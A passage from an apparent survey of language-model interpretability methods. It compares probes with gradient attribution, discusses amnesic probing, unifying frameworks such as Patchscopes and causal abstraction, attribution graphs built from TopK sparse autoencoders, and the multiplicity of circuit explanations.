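$$\alpha=\mathbb E[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)],$$

which is attribution patching applied to the planned edit. The prediction of a linear probe differs from $\alpha$ for three reasons. The slope the probe fits across prompts may differ from the model's slope at each prompt. The edit may change other entries, or other tokens, than the ones that vary with the probe's score. When the edit itself varies between prompts, as in an ablation, it may also be largest where the model is most or least sensitive.

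Guo and colleagues compared the gradient's predictions with the probe's on four models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. For selected features, the effect the gradient predicted for a steering edit was typically 3% to 5% of the effect the probe predicted. Among ablations that had an effect, the gradient predicted the right sign 91–97% of the time and the probe 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted zero effect for any feature active only at earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens still overstated the effects overall.

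The gradient predicted the effects of small steering edits almost exactly, and it usually had the right sign for edits as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, its error was more than half the true effect in most cases. For large but natural edits, the gradient identified the candidate feature with the strongest effect in 16 of 28 groups, compared with 3 for the importance score and 1 for the probe. This is partly expected because the gradient estimates the quantity that the test measures.

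Correlation seems to be a better guide in Jørgensen and Hansen's work. Their method steered almost as well when they skipped estimating each feature's effect on the output and chose features mainly by how well they matched topic tags. The difference in tasks may explain this. Their features distinguish posts about baseball from posts about other things, and steering succeeds if the model writes about baseball. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, where a feature that recognises the topic would hardly vary.

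### Telling "not used" from "changed in the wrong way"

If deleting a probe's direction has no effect, the model may not use the property, or it may read another copy that the deletion left in place. Jiang proposes a simple check, which is to train a new probe on the edited states. If the new probe succeeds, the property is still there. With the state $(y,y)$ and a probe that reads the first entry, there are three possibilities:

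| Later layers read | Effect of deleting the first entry | New probe after this deletion | Effect of deleting both entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first entry | Model fails | Succeeds | Model fails |
| The second entry | None | Succeeds | Model fails |
| Neither | None | Succeeds | None |

Deleting both entries can distinguish the last two rows, but deleting only the first can't. The first row also shows that a large drop doesn't prove that the model needs the information itself. A new probe can still read the information elsewhere, so the drop may only show that later layers read it from a particular place.

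Jiang ran both tests on small four-layer models, including transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, which updates a state as it reads. Two of the tasks were to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and to combine a sequence of permutations. Deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, but new probes could still read the information almost as accurately as before, so the small drop didn't rule out that the models used it. Jiang then used amnesic probing to delete up to 100 of the 128 directions. This reduced accuracy above chance by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The models did depend on the readable information, although the first test had suggested otherwise.

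The random control matters here, as it did for BERT, because deleting 100 random directions reduced performance on the bracket task by between 31% and 64%. For the transformer, the comparison was more informative at 32 directions, where removing the probes' directions reduced performance by 83% and removing random ones reduced it by 4%.

Even repeated deletion removes only what linear probes can find, and it often reached the limit of 100 directions before new probes fell to chance. In one run of Mamba on the odd-or-even task, new probes fell to chance after 23 deletions, but the model's accuracy didn't change. This suggests that a model can use information that a probe can't read, contrary to what Elazar and colleagues had assumed. It is hard to see how, though, since this was the model's last layer and little computation remained.

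Suppose a probe detects the Golden Gate Bridge concept, but steering the model by adding the probe's direction doesn't make it mention the bridge. A researcher could first delete all linearly readable information about the bridge at that layer and check whether the model can still answer questions about it. If this does much more damage than deleting random directions, the model depends on that information at that layer. The researcher could then replace the deleted part with its value from a text about another bridge, as in an interchange intervention. If the model's answers then fit the other bridge, the probe found information that the model uses, and the original edit failed because it changed the state in the wrong way.

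## What the frameworks leave out

Patchscopes, the encoder–decoder form, the shared attribution techniques, causal abstraction and the tensor product hypothesis each recover several methods from one formula or operation. No method appears in all five. In the table, "derived" means the framework yields the method in its usual form. "Changed" means the method fits only with an added or altered step, such as one that maps the logit lens's output back to the hidden state. A dash means the framework doesn't cover the method. The entries reflect only what each framework's own paper covers, so they leave out translations that others could devise, such as writing a probe as a Patchscope.

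| Method | Patchscopes | Encoder–decoder | Attribution | Causal abstraction | Tensor products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | – | Changed | – | Changed | Derived |
| Logit and tuned lens | Derived | Changed | – | – | – |
| SAE | – | Derived | – | Changed | Derived |
| Activation patching | Derived | – | Derived | Derived | Derived |
| Attribution patching | – | – | Derived | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | – | – | Derived | Changed | – |
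| LIME | – | – | Derived | Derived | – |
| Influence functions | – | – | Derived | – | – |
| Steering vectors | – | – | – | Changed | – |
| Distributed alignment search | – | – | – | Derived | – |
| Additive analogies | – | – | – | – | Derived |
| Task vectors, parameter decomposition | – | – | – | – | – |
| Attribution graphs | – | – | – | – | – |

Activation patching is the only method that more than two frameworks derive. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) left it out of *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* because earlier work had pointed to its limits in applications such as model editing. Their own interventions also replace a hidden state in the middle of a run, so they seem to have excluded patching because of what it is used for rather than how it works. Ghandeharioun and colleagues made a similar choice about probing. They gave it no configuration in Patchscopes,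 but the encoder–decoder paper, which Ghandeharioun co-wrote, treats a probe as a dictionary with a single entry.

"Derived" is also a stronger claim in some columns than in others. In causal abstraction, patching is the basic operation. Zhang and McCoy treat it as an experiment whose success needs explaining, since swapping two states could change the answer in a sensible way only if the states have a systematic structure. They derive four methods but say only that steering vectors and causal abstraction are consistent with their hypothesis.

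### Weights, training, long outputs and other models

The frameworks mostly describe what a network computes on a given input and take its weights as fixed. A task vector is the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the model it came from. Cirillo and colleagues group task vectors with SAEs, as ways of isolating something a model has learned. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights of one network into a sum of simpler parts,

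$$W=\sum_c W_c,$$

and looks for a split in which the network needs only a few parts for any one input. For example, a layer that doubles its first entry and triples its second has the parts $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,3)$. On the input $(1,0)$, removing the second part changes nothing. The hidden state $(2,0)$ records what the layer did to this input, while the parts describe what it would do to any input.

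Two of the frameworks could probably extend to weights. Geiger and colleagues define an intervention broadly enough to include any rule that turns a network's old mechanisms into new ones, which covers edits to the weights, but the methods they recover act on inputs and activations. One could also switch each part $W_c$ on and off and give it an attribution score. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) already attributes outputs to weights as well as to representations.

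Change during training is harder to fit into these frameworks. Influence functions concern only the final model, so they don't show when a representation formed or what it replaced. A researcher can apply any method in the table to versions of a model saved at different stages of training, but none of the five frameworks includes a rule for matching the parts found at one stage with those found at the next. Without such a rule, it is hard to tell whether a feature has changed or only the dictionary used to describe it.

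The frameworks are also easiest to apply to a single prediction. A model that writes a 300-token reply makes 300 predictions, and each token it chooses becomes input for the next. Gradients don't pass through the choice of token. Suppose a hidden state leads a model to begin a refusal with "Sorry". The rest of the refusal may follow from that word, so an attribution for the fiftieth token could credit "Sorry" and miss the state that produced it.

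*Risk and Refusal* (2026) addresses this by merging the graphs for individual tokens into one graph for each response. It covers 20 replies by three small models to disclosures of suicidal thoughts. One of the models had no suitable dictionaries, so the paper uses a related model in its place. The paper presents the merged graphs as descriptions of which concepts recur, not as causal mechanisms. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces attribution over several turns of a conversation in which the model acts as an agent. Its ranking of methods stayed the same across repeated runs, but the ranking could be stable even if every method missed the same links.

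The frameworks differ in the types of model they cover. Patchscopes needs a model that can write an answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues worked on transformers that generate text, but they don't limit the framework to one architecture. Zhang and McCoy's experiments include recurrent networks, but all their data have a fixed structure. Causal abstraction applies to any system of variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. They merge the successive values at each place in the list into one variable, which gives a simpler model whose solution is the sorted list.

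Individual methods have spread to more kinds of models than the frameworks have. Cirillo and colleagues describe a study of a speech model in which the logit lens projects intermediate states onto emotions instead of words. Other researchers have trained SAEs on diffusion models, which generate images, and suppressed an unwanted concept by multiplying the matching activations by a negative number. This works only if the SAE's dictionary contains the concept. A diffusion model also builds its image over many steps, so explaining a whole image raises much the same problem as explaining a long reply.

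### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which dictionary features contributed to one output, and through which other features. Researchers build the graph by combining an SAE or similar dictionary with gradient attribution, then check it with interventions.

To build one, a researcher first needs a dictionary for each layer. This can be an SAE or a transcoder. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward module's output from its input through a few active features. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), for instance, combines three open models with public transcoders. The researcher then runs a prompt, takes the active features as the graph's nodes, and calculates how strongly each one affects later ones. Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the connections between two adjacent layers as

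$$W=EJD.$$

$D$ holds the earlier SAE's decoder directions, $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the computation between the layers, and $E$ is the later SAE's encoder. The entry $W_{ji}$ estimates how much the score of later feature $j$ rises when earlier feature $i$ becomes one unit more active. To check a connection, the researcher switches off feature $i$ and sees whether $j$ changes as predicted.

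Existing frameworks describe each of these steps. The encoder–decoder form covers $E$ and $D$, the attribution techniques cover $J$, and causal abstraction can describe the check. They miss an effect that appears when the steps are combined. Many SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A derivative describes what happens if the same features stay active, but an intervention can change which features are active.

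Suppose $k=1$ and features A and B have scores of 5 and 4.9, so only A is active. Switching off an earlier feature lowers A's score by 0.2 and doesn't change B's. The graph predicts that A's activation will fall to 4.8 and B's will stay at 0. But B now has the higher score, so A's activation drops to 0 and B's rises to 4.9.

Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs for three small Pythia models. Switching off one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the change in activations (measured as squared length). Lowering a feature's activation by a tenth changed the selection in only 19–25% of cases.

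Li proposes a "margin graph", which adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, active or not, and then repeats the selection. In the example, this gives exactly the right answer. On one of the Pythia-70M pairs, it reduced the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The ordinary graph's error was only 0.075 on a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score, so most of the error comes from the cutoff, not the gradient. JumpReLU dictionaries such as Gemma Scope also have a cutoff, but Li didn't test any.

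Errors also build up along a path. Li predicted the change in one layer's features, converted it back into a change in the hidden state, and used that to predict the next layer, with an error of 0.884. The error was only 0.053 when Li took the derivative through both steps without converting to the middle dictionary's readable features.

The graph also depends on the training run that produced the dictionary. Li trained pairs of SAEs from six random seeds on the same two layers of Pythia-70M, rewrote each feature from one run as a sparse combination of features from another, and measured how much of the first run's graph this translation recovered. It recovered 85% using all the other run's features, but 47% using only the active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the activation cutoff recovered 73% of the loss. Two runs that differed only in the order of their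 training data had a similar loss. The model itself was the same throughout, so anyone who compares graphs from two stages of a model's training would have to show a larger difference than these runs produced.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looks for features that two transcoders share when they are trained with different seeds. In most settings tried on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, more than half of these shared features closely matched single neurons. Wider transcoders added few new stable features. The features that reliably reappear may therefore be largely ones that the neurons already provided.

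Two papers examine other kinds of stability, but neither shows whether a newly trained dictionary would give the same graph. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs that explain a probe's reading instead of an output token, combining two kinds of method that most frameworks keep separate. From the early middle layers onwards, graphs for adjacent layers overlapped by about 0.9 on the prompts shown. *Prompt PerturbAItions* separates features that stay steady when someone rewords the prompt from those that vary.

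### Different explanations of one behaviour

Retraining a dictionary changes the parts a researcher builds an explanation from. But even when the parts are fixed, different explanations can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Their XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

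They tried two ways of finding an explanation. One starts with a circuit that gives the right outputs by itself, then looks for logic gates whose values match the neurons' activations. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that pass every interchange intervention. Neither gave a unique answer:

- several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error
- a single circuit had several valid interpretations
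- different algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%
- one algorithm reached 100% at several places in the same network

Only two candidate algorithms were tested for XOR, and both passed perfectly. This is less surprising given that XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few swaps on which a wrong algorithm could fail. Larger tasks allow more tests, but they also have many more candidate algorithms.

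Some of the variety may reflect what the network really does. Suppose a network has these four neurons, with inputs $A$ and $B$ that are 0 or 1:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1),\quad g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B),\quad g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(B-A).$$

Both $h_1-2h_2$ and $g_1+g_2$ equal 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the network adds these results and answers "true" when the total exceeds 0.5, deleting either pair of neurons doesn't change its answers. The $h$ neurons compute "at least one, but not both", and the $g$ neurons compute "A without B, or B without A". These explanations are incompatible under Méloux and colleagues' definition, yet each correctly describes half of the network. But this redundancy can't explain why one circuit has several interpretations.

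In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the tests themselves within limits a reasonable analyst might accept. The study concerns the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. This documentation is of little use if two competent analysts using the same tool on the same system would contradict each other.

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John, and combined published options for seven choices, including how to search for a circuit, what to replace the removed parts with, how to score the result and where to set the cutoff. One search option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the cutoff. A fixed program turned each of the other 7,561 results into a statement about which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how many components take part. The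 table shows how often two results led to different statements.

| Results compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same scoring metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, statement about layers only | 38.2% |

The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers and many components, followed by late layers and few components (28%). The median overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 4%.

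Differences in circuit size explain part of this conflict. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely within one of 1,000 has an overlap of only 1%. A small circuit may also contain just the last steps before the output, while a larger one reaches further back. In addition, one scoring metric supplied 52% of the results after the cutoff rejected most of those from the other three. The third row of the table is therefore the fairest measure. At 27%, the circuits agree more often than random ones, so they carry some information, but an auditor would be unlikely to accept that rate. Mahale also reports that the circuits' functions agree barely more than chance, which is evidence against their being one mechanism in different forms. These results all come from one small model and one task.

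A method's scores can hide such differences. *Matryoshka attribution* trained its method from three seeds on the MIB benchmark's tasks. The method's average score for finding circuits was 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.038 across seeds. The circuits therefore performed about equally well, but they may still have contained different components.

Pluralists in the philosophy of science reply that several explanations can coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they deliberately fixed both the question and the way of simplifying, so their results aren't examples of it. They also discuss the more pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict the model's behaviour or help someone change it. Someone who expects an explanation to provide understanding might need stricter criteria or several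 kinds of test. Geiger and colleagues also leave the choice of criteria open, since they think the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation.

The pragmatic position suits an engineer who wants to repair a model and can check whether the repair worked. It is less useful to Mahale's auditor, who receives a description without knowing which of thousands of defensible settings produced it. A regulator could prescribe the settings so that analysts agree more often, but this wouldn't make the resulting description more accurate than the others.

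### Two predictions from one formula

Li's ordinary graph and margin graph both start from $W=EJD$ and use the same dictionaries. They differ only in whether they select the active features again. The margin graph was much better at predicting which features an intervention switches on, which might suggest that it also predicts the model's behaviour better.

Li tested this on subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer the verb form that matches the subject. For each of 4,893 interventions, Li inserted each graph's predicted features into the model and compared the resulting shift in the model's preference with the true shift. The table's two columns use different units, so only the order within each column matters.

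| Prediction | Error in features | Error in verb preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph | 0.739 | 0.146 |
| Margin graph | 0.121 | 0.285 |
| No change | 1 | 0.237 |

The margin graph did worse on the verbs than predicting no change. The example with A and B suggests why. When B replaces A, the decoder removes 5 units of one direction and adds 4.9 of another, although the hidden state barely changes. In the real model, the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but Li's test held that part fixed.

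The margin graph is better for finding which features respond to an edit, and the ordinary graph is better for predicting the verb, at least on this task and pair of SAEs. The formula they share doesn't determine which of these an explanation should get right. A researcher who needs only the changed features can rerun that part of the model instead of using either graph. For 48 interventions at one position, this took 2.9 milliseconds on the GPU Li used, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph.
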